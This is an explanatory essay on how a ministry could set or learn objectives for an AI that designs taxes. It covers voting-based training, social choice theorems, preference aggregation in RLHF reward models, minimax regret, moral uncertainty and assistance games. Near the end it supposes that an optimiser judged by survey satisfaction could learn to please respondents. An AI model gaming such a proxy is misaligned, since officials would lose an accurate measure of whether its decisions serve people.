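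The last row of the table compares the AI's rule with a version trained on simulated players who learned to maximise their own winnings. When players started with unequal coins, this version paid mainly the three poorer players. It was less popular than the AI's rule even though those players had three of the four votes, because the human players who started with more coins soon stopped contributing, the fund shrank, and the poorer players lost out too. When everyone started with the same coins, the two versions were about equally popular. A ministry that wants to design a popular tax therefore needs good evidence of how people behave, even if it lets them vote on the result.

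The model of voting used by Koster and colleagues supplied something very similar to an objective, although they say their approach spares AI researchers from having to choose one for each problem. When two rules pay people nearly the same, winning more simulated votes is roughly equivalent to raising the sum of everyone's payouts, each divided by that player's starting coins. A coin for someone who started with 2 therefore counted about five times as much as a coin for someone who started with 10. The researchers took these welfare weights from people's votes, so the weights reflect how people vote when their own money is at stake. That may differ from what the same people would consider fair between strangers.

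### Starting from a random rule

*HCMD-zero* (Balaguer, Köster and colleagues, 2022) describes a version that doesn't need a strong rival for training. The AI began with a random sharing rule. Each group played two games under this rule and voted for the game they preferred, so the games differed only in how the players behaved. The researchers trained simulated players on these results, and the AI improved its rule by competing against copies of itself for the simulated players' votes. New people then played under the improved rule, and the process repeated.

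After seven repetitions, the AI reached a rule much like the earlier one, using about a quarter as many games. The rule won 54.3% of the votes against liberal egalitarian sharing, just short of conventional statistical significance. The repetition was useful because people changed their behaviour as the rule changed. Simulated players trained on early games became steadily worse at predicting behaviour in later ones.

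A tax ministry could hardly copy this method, since people would have to live under random taxes at first. Balaguer and colleagues say it suits only situations where it is safe to try unfinished rules. They suggest that real applications might start from simulated data or exclude harmful policies in advance, but the second option would require someone to decide which policies are harmful.

### What a vote leaves open

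A vote can't determine who should take part in it. Koster and colleagues recruited people online in Britain and the United States, but a real tax also affects children and future taxpayers, who can't vote. In every unequal group in the study, the poorer players outnumbered the richer one. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that in other settings their method could favour a majority at a minority's expense, and suggest building protections into the AI's objective, much as laws protect minorities. Someone would then have to specify how much a minority may lose, which is the kind of judgement the vote was supposed to replace.

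The result also depends on when people vote. The players had tried both rules but hadn't discussed them. Tacchetti and colleagues, some of whom worked on Democratic AI, write that training on votes captures only a limited version of democracy because it leaves out deliberation and institutions. In Stantcheva's survey experiment, a short video changed people's views on progressive taxes. The ministry would have to decide whether to use people's first opinions or their opinions after hearing the arguments.

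People could instead vote on the objective. Shirali, Finocchiaro and Abebe (2024), in *Participatory Objective Design via Preference Elicitation*, study a system for dividing goods among people who also report how much they dislike inequality. The system maximises the sum of everyone's satisfaction, including their feelings about inequality. The total value people get from the goods falls by an amount that depends on how strongly they dislike inequality, not on how many people take part. But one person's loss can grow in proportion to the size of the group. The designer still chooses which objectives people can support, and chooses to combine their answers by adding them up.

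### When majorities go round in a circle

Suppose a town has to raise $12 million from three equally large groups, and everyone votes for whichever tax costs their own group less.

| Tax | Renters pay | Homeowners pay | Shopkeepers pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business tax | $3m | $4m | $5m |
| Sales tax | $5m | $3m | $4m |
| Property tax | $4m | $5m | $3m |

Homeowners and shopkeepers prefer the sales tax to the business tax. Renters and shopkeepers prefer the property tax to the sales tax. Renters and homeowners prefer the business tax to the property tax. Although each group's ranking is consistent, every tax loses to another by two votes to one, so an AI system that always switched to a tax the majority preferred would never settle on one.

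The town could vote on two of the taxes first and then vote between the winner and the third. But the tax left out of the first vote always wins, so whoever sets the order chooses the tax.

Voters can exploit the order too. Suppose the first vote is between the sales tax and the property tax. If everyone votes honestly, the property tax wins and then loses to the business tax, which is the worst result for shopkeepers. If shopkeepers instead vote for the sales tax in the first round, it wins both rounds, and they pay $4 million instead of $5 million. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite separately proved that if a voting rule always picks a single winner, doesn't use chance, and allows at least three options to win, then either one person dictates the result or someone will sometimes gain by voting dishonestly.

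In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that changing the voting rule can't remove the underlying difficulty. Arrow considered rules that turn people's rankings of three or more options into a ranking for society, without circles. The theorem has four conditions:

- The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, society ranks it higher.
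- Society's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No one person's preferences always prevail.

No rule can meet all four conditions and always avoid circles. Majority voting meets the conditions but can produce circles. Giving options points according to their place in each person's ranking avoids circles but breaks the third condition, because moving another option in the rankings can change which of two options has more points.

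Arrow's theorem applies only to rules that use rankings alone. A ministry that adds or multiplies people's utilities avoids this limit, but it can't learn from votes how to compare one person's utility with another's.

### One tax rate and the voter in the middle

Circles don't arise in some simple tax decisions. Suppose a third worker, who earns 2 units an hour, joins the two-worker economy, in which the others earn 1 and 3. The government still charges everyone a single rate and divides the revenue equally. Each worker's favourite rate is

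t = (M − y) / (2M − y)

where y is what the worker would earn without a tax and M is the average of y. If the formula gives a negative number, the worker's favourite rate is zero. Without a tax the three workers would earn 1, 4 and 9, so their favourite rates are 44%, 12.5% and zero.

A majority prefers 12.5% to any other rate. The two better-paid workers prefer it to anything higher, and the two worse-paid workers prefer it to anything lower. This works because the workers' preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each worker becomes steadily worse off as the rate moves away from their favourite in either direction. Single-peaked preferences avoid Arrow's result because they violate the first condition. No voter comparing three tax rates ranks the middle one last, whereas each of the town's taxes is some group's last choice.

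Workers also have no reason to lie about their favourite rate if the government adopts the middle one. If the lowest-paid worker claimed to want 90%, the middle answer would still be 12.5%.

However, this vote ignores how much people gain or lose. The lowest-paid worker's utility would be 46% higher at a rate of 44%, but that doesn't affect the result. Maximizing the sum of the three workers' utilities would give a rate of zero, and maximin would give 44%. The vote picks the rate that is best for the middle worker, which is a different objective that nobody had to state.

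Economists have used models of this kind since the 1970s to explain how democracies choose a single tax rate, as Zoutman, Jacobs and Jongen (2016) note in *Redistributive Politics and the Tyranny of the Middle Class*. But the ministry's AI can set a separate rate for each income band. Two groups can then often gain by shifting some of the tax to a third, as in the town, and majority votes can go in circles again. Giving the AI more ways to improve the tax therefore makes it harder for the AI to learn from majority votes which tax is best.

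### Working backwards from existing taxes

A ministry could also look at the taxes that politicians have already chosen. The inverse-optimum method finds the welfare weights that would make an existing tax the best one. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) cites a 1977 study by Christiansen as an early example, and notes that the method assumes the government maximises a weighted sum of people's welfare.

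For top earners, the earlier formula for the best rate can be rearranged to give the weight:

g = 1 − a × e × t / (1 − t)

For the American top rate of 42.5%, this gives a weight of 0.72 if the elasticity is 0.25, 0.37 if it is 0.57, and about zero if it is 0.9. The first and last are the weights of the two officials who defended that rate. An economist who uses the wrong elasticity will therefore attribute the wrong values to the government. Even with the right elasticity, the result may mislead if the politicians who set the rate believed in a different one.

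The Netherlands has unusually good data for this method. Before each national election, the major parties submit detailed tax and benefit plans to a non-partisan economic institute, which publishes their likely effects. *Revealed social preferences of Dutch political parties* (Jacobs, Jongen and Zoutman, 2017) uses these plans to infer how much weight each party gives to people at different income levels. Every party gave more weight to people with middle incomes than to the poor, and almost none to the rich. The parties' weights hardly differed from those implied by the existing tax system.

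The 2016 version of the study compared four parties, from socialists to conservative liberals, in the 2002 election. Left-wing parties gave more weight to the poor and less to the rich than right-wing parties did, but the differences were small. The weights on middle incomes were high because, in all the plans, marginal tax rates (including the loss of benefits as people earn more) rose with income up to the most common income level. In the standard theory, these rates should fall over that range if poorer people have higher weights.

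These weights may have little to do with what the parties considered fair. Zoutman and colleagues suggest that parties may have been competing for middle-income voters, avoiding positions that would make coalitions hard to form, or giving in to interest groups that block reform. An AI that learned its objective from these taxes would treat the political strength of the middle class as a reason to give middle-income people more money.

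Mistakes by politicians or researchers can distort the weights too. The 2016 version found slightly negative weights for the rich, which would mean that cutting the top rate would raise revenue and benefit everyone. Such a mistake is a more likely explanation than every party wanting to hurt the rich for its own sake. Politicians may have misjudged how people respond to taxes, or the researchers' elasticity may have been too high.

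Using these weights to redesign the same tax is also circular. If the ministry infers a weight of 0.72 from a rate of 42.5%, the AI will recommend 42.5% unless the ministry changes another number. For example, if new evidence raised the elasticity from 0.25 to 0.57, the AI would recommend about 25%. But if the politicians had assumed 0.57 all along, their weight on top earners was 0.37, and they have no reason to change the rate.

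The method is more useful for questioning politicians than for replacing their judgement. If a minister says the poor come first but proposes a tax that gives more weight to middle incomes, the minister can change the tax, dispute the elasticities, or admit to another aim.

The weights can also be useful as measures of cost rather than as values. Hendren (2020), in *Measuring Economic Efficiency Using Inverse-Optimum Weights*, interprets them as the cost to the government of giving one more dollar to people at each income level. Using American tax data, Hendren finds that a dollar of benefit to the poor should count roughly 1.5 to 2 times as much as a dollar to the rich, because a less progressive tax could turn a dollar of benefit to the poor into $1.50 to $2 for the rich.

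Suppose a new bus line is worth $100 to poor people and costs rich people $130. A government that simply added up gains and losses would reject it. But if the government built the line and also made taxes slightly less progressive, it could take the $100 back from the poor and give the rich $150 to $200. The poor would be no worse off, and the rich would gain $20 to $70 overall. This reasoning holds whether or not the existing tax is fair. But it doesn't show whether the government should take the $100 back, so a ministry can't use it to decide how progressive the tax ought to be.

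### The voting rule inside human ratings

Developers have trained language models on people's judgements for years, mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and a program learns to give each answer a score, r, that predicts their choices. The developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. The usual formula for the probability that people prefer answer x to answer y is

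P(x beats y) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(y) − r(x)))

This formula treats disagreement between raters as random error around shared preferences. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when raters actually want different things, the scores rank answers by Borda count, a voting rule, given enough data and a sufficiently flexible program. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of being preferred to the alternatives.

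The proof depends on how the program fits the scores. Raising an answer's score improves the fit if the answer wins more comparisons than the score predicts, and lowering it improves the fit if the answer wins fewer. At the best fit, every answer's predicted win rate therefore equals its actual one. Since a higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, the scores must rank answers by their actual win rates. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces this mathematics back to the logician Ernst Zermelo.

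Suppose 60% of raters prefer a flat tax and 40% prefer a progressive one. The developers add a second version of the progressive tax with a more confusing form, and everyone likes it slightly less than the original.

| Option | Wins against flat | Wins against progressive | Wins against confusing version | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Progressive | 40% | – | 100% | **70%** |
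| Confusing version | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The flat tax would win by 60% to 40% if the confusing version of the progressive tax were left out. Including that version gives the original progressive tax the highest score, because it beats the confusing one so easily. Halpern and colleagues warn that this is a particular problem for language models, which can produce many versions of the same answer. The scores may then depend on how many versions happened to be in the training data.

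Another technical choice, which a developer might think only removes noise, can reverse the result again. Halpern and colleagues report that many developers replace the raters' split on each pair with the majority's answer before training. The program then ranks options by how many pairs they win. The flat tax wins two and the progressive tax wins one, so the program recommends the flat tax.

Raters who understand the method can manipulate it. If the flat tax's supporters all claimed to prefer the confusing version to the original, the progressive tax's average would fall to 40% and the flat tax would win with 60%. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) adds that raters can influence the result by choosing which comparisons to provide.

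Comparisons also don't show how much is at stake for a minority. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to American colleges. Suppose 80% of the students are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. If the information lowers each well-off student's utility by 1 and raises each low-income student's by 50, including it raises average utility by 9.2, but 80% of the comparisons favor leaving it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover average utility from such comparisons, however many people make them. They also note that giving more influence to people with extreme preferences could be dangerous.

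Their remedy is to learn a range of scores for each answer, so that developers can see where raters disagree. They tested it on a dataset in which some raters had judged how helpful answers were and others how harmless. The method detected the conflict even though the data didn't include which standard each rater had used. A ministry could use a similar method to find the tax questions on which people disagree most, but it would still have to decide how to settle them.

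A single score for each option can't represent the town's circle, a limitation that *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) discusses. If the property tax scores higher than the sales tax, and the sales tax higher than the business tax, the business tax can't score higher than the property tax. Halpern and colleagues describe newer methods that skip the scores and look for a random way of choosing that no other way of choosing can beat on average. For the town, this means giving each tax a one-in-three chance.

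Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) describe the hidden rule differently in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. They assume that people's preferences depend on a fixed list of features of each answer and that the training questions resemble those the model will later face. Under these assumptions, training on pooled ratings has the same average effect on people's welfare as having the model pick a rater at random for each question and copy their choice. If 70% of the ratings come from people in one country, their views get 70% of the influence, whether or not anyone intended this.

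Wojtowicz and colleagues also find that raters have no reason to lie if each one always makes the same choice between the same two answers. This is compatible with Siththaranjan and colleagues' result, which describes a different use of the ratings. In Wojtowicz and colleagues' model, every question has two possible answers, and an answer becomes more likely as its support grows, so a dishonest rating can only make the rater's preferred answer less likely. The last rounds of the Democratic AI game worked similarly, since a rule with three of a group's four votes had a 75% chance of being used. A tax optimiser instead looks for the highest score among many options, so a dishonest rating of one tax can help another to win.

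Wojtowicz and colleagues applied their model to ratings of chatbot answers by 2,387 people. Training on pooled ratings and maximising the group's total welfare each left some people worse off than choosing answers at random would have. Setting a minimum level of welfare for each person could prevent this, which amounts to giving extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below it. A higher minimum protected people better but reduced average welfare. The researchers leave open who should choose the minimum, and point out that developers already make a similar choice when they decide whose ratings to collect.

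## Choosing a policy while the objective is disputed

Whether a ministry writes its objective or learns it, somebody has to decide how to combine different people's interests. Officials who can't agree on that can consider several objectives and look for a tax that does reasonably well under all of them. Many of the methods for doing this come from research on making decisions when the facts are uncertain. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) describes how a planner can choose a policy without first deciding which scientific theory is true. The ministry can use the same methods with rival objectives in place of rival theories.

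Manski writes that decision theorists agree nobody should choose an option if another does at least as well in every possible case and better in some. Choosing among the remaining options is the hard part.

### Discarding what every view rejects

Using Pareto efficiency alone, a ministry can rule out a tax only if some alternative makes someone better off and nobody worse off. It can rule out more taxes if its officials agree that more income is better and that a dollar matters more to a poorer person. In 1983 Anthony Shorrocks proved that every welfare function consistent with these two assumptions ranks one income distribution above another if its generalised Lorenz curve is higher at some points and lower at none. To draw the curve, a statistician adds up incomes from the poorest person upwards and divides each running total by the size of the population. Unlike an ordinary Lorenz curve,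 it reflects how much income there is as well as how evenly people share it.

Suppose one tax leaves three people with 2, 5 and 8, and another leaves them with 4, 5 and 7. The running totals are 2, 7 and 15 under the first tax and 4, 9 and 16 under the second. The officials can discard the first tax, although the richest person prefers it.

Bellù and Liberati (2005), in *Social Welfare Analysis of Income Distributions*, show why the ordinary curve isn't enough. Five people have incomes of 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15, and a policy gives the middle person 2 more. Nobody loses, but the ordinary curves cross because the poorest two now have a smaller share of the total. The policy passes the generalised test. If the richest person loses 2 instead and nobody gains, the ordinary curve shows more equality, but the change fails the generalised test.

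The test often leaves many options. Lando and Bertoli-Barsotti note in *Weak orderings for intersecting Lorenz curves* that ordinary Lorenz curves cross in most cases. When they cross and the two distributions have the same total, the generalised curves cross too. The generalised test can still be useful when totals differ. In *Inequality comparisons with ordinal data*, Jenkins (2020) applied a version of it to life satisfaction in six countries and found a substantial number of unanimous rankings.

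A ministry comparing taxes for a single country will probably find the test less useful, because the taxes that most help the poor often reduce the total. In the two-worker economy, if officials apply the test to utilities, it discards every tax above 44%, all of which Pareto efficiency had already discarded. If they apply it to after-tax incomes, it leaves only the rates from 0 to 37.5%. This discards the best tax under maximin, because incomes don't measure how tired people are.

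The same policy is sometimes best under rival objectives. Chang and colleagues prove that if every acceptable set of kidney swaps provides the same number of transplants, the same lottery is best under a large class of fairness objectives. When the number of transplants varies, the best lottery can depend on which of these objectives is used. Taxes usually resemble this harder case, because redistribution changes how much there is to share.

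### Frontiers and small portfolios

The ministry could show people the efficient policies and let them choose. Wilms and Heitz treat fairness as a second goal alongside the decision-maker's own, and work out the most the decision-maker can achieve at each level of fairness. They point out that a court hearing a discrimination case may need to know whether a lender could have met its goals with less inequality. Because this frontier covers every possible decision rule, the court can use it as a benchmark that doesn't depend on the lender's software.

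For the two workers, a single curve would show every efficient combination of utilities. A real tax with many brackets affects millions of people, and its frontier could be far too large to inspect. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2025) adds that a frontier gives decision-makers little guidance on how to weigh one group's gains against another's.

One approach is to compute a portfolio, a small set of policies that contains at least one good option for every welfare function in a family. The functions in this family differ in their inequality aversion, ρ, and range from the average, which ignores inequality, to maximin, which counts only the worst-off person. The algorithm first finds the best policy for a very high ρ. It then lowers ρ for as long as it can guarantee that this policy scores at least, say, 90% of the best possible score at each ρ. When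 it no longer can, it adds the best policy for the current ρ and repeats the process until it reaches the average. The upper limit on the number of policies grows slowly with the ratio between the largest and smallest rewards that people can receive, so squaring the ratio only doubles the limit.

The table gives the lowest share of the best score that each portfolio achieved for any welfare function the researchers checked.

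| Problem | One policy | Small portfolio |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing aid among 12 groups of neighbourhoods after a disaster | 71% | 99.8% with four policies |
| Choosing who gets calls from an Indian maternal-health programme | 92% | 98% with two policies |
| Choosing which routes a taxi serves | 66% | 97% with three policies |

No portfolio in these tests needed more than ten policies. However, Kim and colleagues chose from sets of policies they had already trained, so the "best" score means the best within the set used.

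In the two-worker economy, a single tax of 29% scores within 8.2% of the best for every ρ. If the ministry offers a choice of 15% and 36%, one of the two is always within 3% of the best. Two options are much easier to discuss than an infinite range of taxes, but the choice between them still matters to both workers. The low-wage worker's utility is 1.00 under the lower tax and 1.36 under the higher one, while the high-wage worker's is 3.89 and 3.00.

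*Provably Small Portfolios for Multiobjective Optimization with Application to Subsidized Facility Location* (Gupta, Moondra and Singh, 2025) applies the idea to pharmacies. In Mississippi, most residents are Black in 35% of all areas but in 61% of those with poor access to a pharmacy. The researchers let profitable pharmacies subsidise unprofitable ones up to a limit the planner sets, and use a portfolio to suggest a few sets of locations. Officials can then debate where to put pharmacies rather than which exponent to use in a formula.

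A portfolio may be small because none of the objectives in its family favours a compromise. In one of Gupta and colleagues' examples, two costs must add up to 1. If each cost falls on a different person, every split is efficient, but a planner who minimises a weighted sum can always do best by putting the whole cost on the person with the lower weight. The two extreme splits therefore form a perfect portfolio, and an official who saw only those would never consider an equal split. *Optimizing generalized Gini indices for fairness in rankings* (2022) describes a similar gap in systems that rank items for users, where varying the settings of one kind of welfare function can't generate every ranking that passes the Lorenz test. Whoever chooses the family decides which policies people see, and a family based only on welfare leaves out the view that taxes should depend on desert.

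### Setting a floor

Officials who can't agree on a formula may still agree that nobody should fall below some level of welfare. The ministry can then maximise total utility among the taxes that meet this floor. In the two-worker economy, a higher floor for the low-wage worker leads to these taxes:

| Floor | Best tax | Total utility | Total lost per extra unit for the low-wage worker |
|---|---|---|---|
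| 0.50 | 0% | 5.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 15% | 4.89 | 0.6 |
| 1.25 | 27% | 4.64 | 1.7 |
| 1.35 | 35% | 4.38 | 4.2 |
| 1.40 | none | – | – |

The last column shows that a floor implies a welfare weight. A ministry that sets the floor at 1.35 gives up 4.2 units of total utility for the last unit that the low-wage worker gains. It would choose the same tax if it had no floor and counted that worker's utility about five times as much as the other worker's. Officials may find it easier to agree on a floor than on a weight, but they should check how much total utility the floor gives up before they commit to it.

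Floors can also conflict with other constraints. If one official demands a floor of 1.35 and another demands that nobody pay more than 30% in tax, no policy satisfies both. Manski complains that philosophers often want to exclude unacceptable policies before comparing the rest, but rarely explain which principle should take priority when two conflict.

### Weighting theories by credence

A ministry could treat uncertainty about fairness as it would uncertainty about the weather, by weighting each possibility by its probability. MacAskill and Ord (2018), in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, argue that people who are unsure which moral theory is right should do this whenever they can. This means multiplying an option's score under each theory by their credence in that theory (the probability they give it), adding the results, and choosing the option with the highest total.

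Suppose an official gives 50% credence to adding utilities and 50% to maximin. With the raw scores, the best tax in the two-worker economy is 21%. If the official averages the utilities instead of adding them, the best tax is 29%, although the sum and the average rank all taxes in the same order. If the official measures each score as a share of the best attainable, it is 34%. The theories don't specify how to compare units on the two scales, so the official has to choose a method.

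*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) devotes a chapter to variance voting, which rescales theories so that their scores vary equally across the options. The result therefore depends on which options are listed. If the list contains every tax from 0 to 44%, combining the two theories gives a tax of 22%. Adding the rates up to 100% raises the result to 35%, even though both workers would be worse off at any of the added rates than at 44%.

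Gustafsson's *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* shows that such rescaling can also lead someone to make a series of choices that is worse than the opposite choices under every theory they take seriously. Suppose an official has equal credence in three theories and has to decide on three reforms. Each reform is good by 1 unit under two of the theories and bad by 3 units under the third, which is different for each reform. If the official rescales each yes-or-no decision separately, the stakes become equal under all three theories, and each reform wins by two theories to one. But under each theory, the three reforms together gain 2 units and lose 3, so adopting them all is worse than adopting none. Scoring the reforms as one package would avoid this, but the official would have to know the later decisions in advance.

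Without rescaling, a theory with enormous stakes can determine the policy even when it has little credence, a problem philosophers call fanaticism. Suppose an official gives 1% credence to a view on which every percentage point of tax is as bad as losing 1,000 units of utility. Each point then carries an expected loss of 10 units. Total utility in the two-worker economy never exceeds 5, so the official would always choose a tax of zero.

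It is also unclear whose credences a ministry should use, since its officials may each be certain of a different theory. The ministry could weight each theory by the share of citizens who believe it, but the weights would then reflect how popular a theory is rather than how likely it is to be right.

### Minimising the largest regret

The ministry can use minimax regret without assigning credences to the objectives. A tax's regret under an objective is the gap between its score and the best attainable score under that objective. The ministry finds each tax's largest regret across the objectives, then chooses the tax whose largest regret is smallest.

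An official may be undecided between the sum of utilities and maximin, and measure regret as a share of the best attainable score. The sum is 5 − 5t², so a tax of t reduces it by a share of t² from its maximum. Under maximin, the score is the low-wage worker's utility, which is 4.5(4/9 − t)² below its maximum of 25/18, a share of (0.8 − 1.8t)².

| Tax | Loss under the sum | Loss under maximin | Larger loss |
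|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 64% | 64% |
| 20% | 4% | 19.4% | 19.4% |
| 2/7, or about 29% | 8.2% | 8.2% | 8.2% |
| 35% | 12.3% | 2.9% | 12.3% |
| 44% | 19.8% | 0% | 19.8% |

The larger of the two losses is smallest where they are equal, which happens when t = 0.8 − 1.8t, so t = 2/7. This is also the single tax that came within 8.2% of the best for every ρ, because choosing a portfolio of one policy is the same problem.

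If the official measures regret in units of utility instead, the two losses are 5t² and 4.5(4/9 − t)². They are equal at a tax of about 22%, where each is about 0.23. Using average utility rather than the sum gives 25%. The rule for handling a disagreement about values therefore depends on a further value judgement about which losses are equally bad.

Some scales are better justified than others. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) says that regret has no obvious concrete meaning, but suggests thinking of the largest regret as the most compensation a policymaker might have to pay. That reading favours 22%, because utility in the two-worker economy is measured in units of spending, and 0.23 units would make up the loss under either objective. Shares suit an official who thinks both views deserve the same proportional concession. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) treats minimax regret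 and several other rules as different ways of settling a bargain between groups.

This weakens the claim that minimax regret is neutral, since anyone free to rescale the objectives could get any tax between 0 and 44%. It is less of a problem for using the rule to find a compromise, because the three scales considered here give taxes between 22% and 29%, a much narrower range than before. Raising the tax from 22% to 29% increases the low-wage worker's utility by about 10% and reduces the high-wage worker's by about 8%. The ministry could try each scale that someone seriously defends and publish the full range of resulting taxes.

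The choice of objectives can matter more than the scale. If the ministry also includes an official who cares only about equality, the tax that minimises the largest proportional loss rises from 29% to 58%, although both workers prefer 44%. The number of people who hold a view makes no difference, so one extreme official can change the result substantially. Discarding inefficient taxes first would prevent this mistake, but someone would still have to decide which views to include.

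Economists have applied minimax regret to a real dispute about values. To compare climate policies, they convert future costs into present ones using a discount rate, which depends partly on forecasts of economic growth and partly on how much people today should care about later generations. DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad (2022), in *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting*, combined six climate models with seven discount rates from 1% to 7%. They calculated the best policy for each of the 42 combinations, added the option of doing nothing, and measured the regret of each policy in every combination. Under all nine sets of assumptions about costs, the policy with the smallest maximum regret was one designed for a 2% discount rate. In most cases, this policy kept warming below 2°C.

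DeCanio and colleagues suggest that people with incompatible values might accept such a policy because it limits how far any of them ends up from their own best option. They acknowledge that treating a sharp moral disagreement as uncertainty is a radical step. Their choice to measure regret in present value probably affects the result too. A cost of $1 a year for ever has a present value of about $100 at a discount rate of 1% but only $14 at 7%, so people who care more about the future tend to have larger regrets. Manski (2026), in *Credible Discourse on Climate Policy*, also points out that the model measures welfare by total world output, regardless of how people share it.

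When the facts are uncertain, minimax regret can favour trying two policies at once. Suppose job training would raise a worker's yearly income by $4,000 to $6,000, and a wage subsidy would raise it by $2,000 to $9,000. Giving everyone training could be up to $5,000 per worker worse than the subsidy, and giving everyone the subsidy could be up to $4,000 worse than training. By Manski's formula, the government should give 5/9 of workers the subsidy and the rest training, which limits the average loss to about $2,200. The government would also learn which policy works better. Splitting people between two rival taxes is harder to defend, because workers with the same income would pay different amounts.

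### Systems that ask what people want

An AI system can also use minimax regret when it doesn't know a user's preferences, though *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty* (2012) says the calculation is often infeasible. Asking the user may be simpler.

Researchers study this problem with assistance games, in which a person and an AI system receive the same reward but only the person knows what it depends on. The system therefore has a reason to ask questions or watch the person before acting. Suppose it knows that an official wants either the highest total utility or the best result for the worst-off. A 29% tax would fall 8.2% short of the best achievable result under either goal. If the system asks first, it can choose the best rate for the official's goal, which is zero for total utility and 44% for the worst-off.

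Most early assistance games involved small grids and simple goals such as collecting lemons. *AssistanceZero* (2025) extended the approach to a building game based on Minecraft with about 10^400 possible goals, so the number of goals a person might have is now less of an obstacle.

Inverse reward design, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, applies similar caution to a written objective. The system treats the objective as evidence of what its author wanted in the situations the author had in mind. If an official wrote a formula for total welfare while thinking about income tax, the formula would be weak evidence of what the official wanted on taxing height. A cautious system would avoid the height tax or ask about it.

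Asking officials about the objective helps less when two of them give honest but conflicting answers. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies systems that serve several people. The designer of such a system still has to supply a welfare function, such as the sum or the minimum of those people's utilities.

People may also stop answering honestly. If the system averaged the two workers' preferred rates of 44% and zero, it would choose 22%. By claiming to want 88%, the low-wage worker could raise the average to 44%, the rate they actually want. Fickinger and colleagues found the same incentive in a simulation in which two people taught a robot by moving around a small grid. The person whose strategy they studied did best by demonstrating their real preferences when the two people wanted similar things, but did better by misleading the robot when they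 wanted very different things.

People have less reason to lie about their preferences if lying leaves them worse off. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020), by Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, describes a system that learns from people while they do work that benefits them. Anyone who pretends to have different preferences does worse at that work, and the researchers designed the system so that honesty is always the best strategy. The system then maximises the sum of everyone's payoffs, but the ministry's officials disagree about whether that is the right objective. People's jobs reveal something about how they value money and free time, but not how they think a society should divide its taxes.

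Asking is still worthwhile, because some apparent disputes are misunderstandings. Two officials who argue about the word "fair" may want the same tax.

### Designing a procedure instead of a goal

The ministry could design a good process for making and revising decisions instead of trying to find the right goal. People who write objectives tend to favour their own interests, and what people want can change, partly because of the institutions they live under. For example, a tax law could expire after five years. An AI system would propose replacements based on several objectives, an independent body would report how each one would affect different groups, and parliament would choose.

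This helps when the facts are uncertain, because the ministry can correct the tax at the next review if people work much less than the model predicted. People who lost the last vote can also try again, which may make them more willing to accept the result in the meantime.

But choosing a procedure also requires a standard, because different procedures lead to different taxes. In the earlier example with three workers, a majority vote leads to a tax of 12.5%. A rule that any change needs everyone's consent would keep an existing rate of 30%. A lottery whose winner sets the tax would give each worker's favourite rate, 44%, 12.5% or zero, an equal chance. Choosing a procedure for the tax it produces still requires an objective for taxes. An official who cares only that everyone has an equal say can't choose between the vote and the lottery, because both meet that standard.

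The ministry could judge procedures by whether people later regret the decisions, but it can't measure regret when it designs the procedures. It would have to use a proxy such as survey satisfaction, and an optimiser could learn to please the people who answer surveys. Manski suggests in his paper on the general welfare that people may also have preferences about how society combines their preferences, and that welfare economics should take these into account. That would provide a standard for procedures, but somebody would still have to choose how to combine people's preferences about procedures.

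Procedures are still useful despite this objection, because people who disagree about taxes may agree that nobody should judge their own case or that losers should be able to appeal. The ministry can use such agreement to discard bad procedures, much as it used dominance to discard bad taxes. Regular reviews would help less, because they would show how people responded to a tax but not how fair it was. Some harm is also permanent, since changing a tax later can't give children back the years they spent in poverty. Before trying a policy, the ministry therefore still has to decide which mistakes would be hardest to forgive.

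## Whether fairness can be an objective at all

A ministry that hedges between several objectives still assumes it can score every tax under each idea of fairness. Some philosophers and computer scientists think this is a mistake. They argue that some values don't fit on a single scale, that fairness depends partly on how officials treat people while making a decision, and that writing an objective for a whole society requires political authority. Amsterdam is a good test of these arguments because the city wrote down what it meant by fairness when it built a program to detect incorrect welfare applications, and then measured the results.

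### Values that don't fit on one scale

An objective gives each policy a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger. The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks options can also be on a par, which no single score can represent. Suppose an official compares taxes of 15% and 36% in the two-worker economy and thinks neither is fairer. If the taxes had equal scores, paying each worker an extra 0.01 under the lower tax would give that tax the higher score, but the official still can't choose between them.

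Goodman points out that this undermines attempts to learn an objective from people's choices. The usual methods assume that an official who picks the 15% tax considers it at least as good as the other, but the official may have found the two on a par and simply picked one. Chang thinks people can choose rationally in such cases by committing to an option, which gives them a reason they didn't have before. Goodman concludes that only people can commit to a conception of fairness, though an AI system can apply it afterwards. The argument is therefore a stronger objection to machines that learn what is fair than to those that follow an objective people have chosen.

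Some philosophers, including John Broome, instead explain hard choices by arguing that "fairer than" is vague, much as "bald" is. On either view, the ministry can use a range of scores instead of one. Suppose the official would accept any weight from 1 to 5 on the low-wage worker's utility, with a weight of 1 on the other worker's, and calls one tax fairer only if it scores higher at every weight in that range. The 15% tax scores higher than the 36% tax at weights below about 2.5 and lower at weights above that. The extra payment raises this threshold only to about 2.6, so neither tax is fairer even with the payment. The range still rules out every tax above 35%, because a 35% tax scores higher than all of them at every weight in the range. An optimiser could discard those taxes and leave people to choose among the rest.

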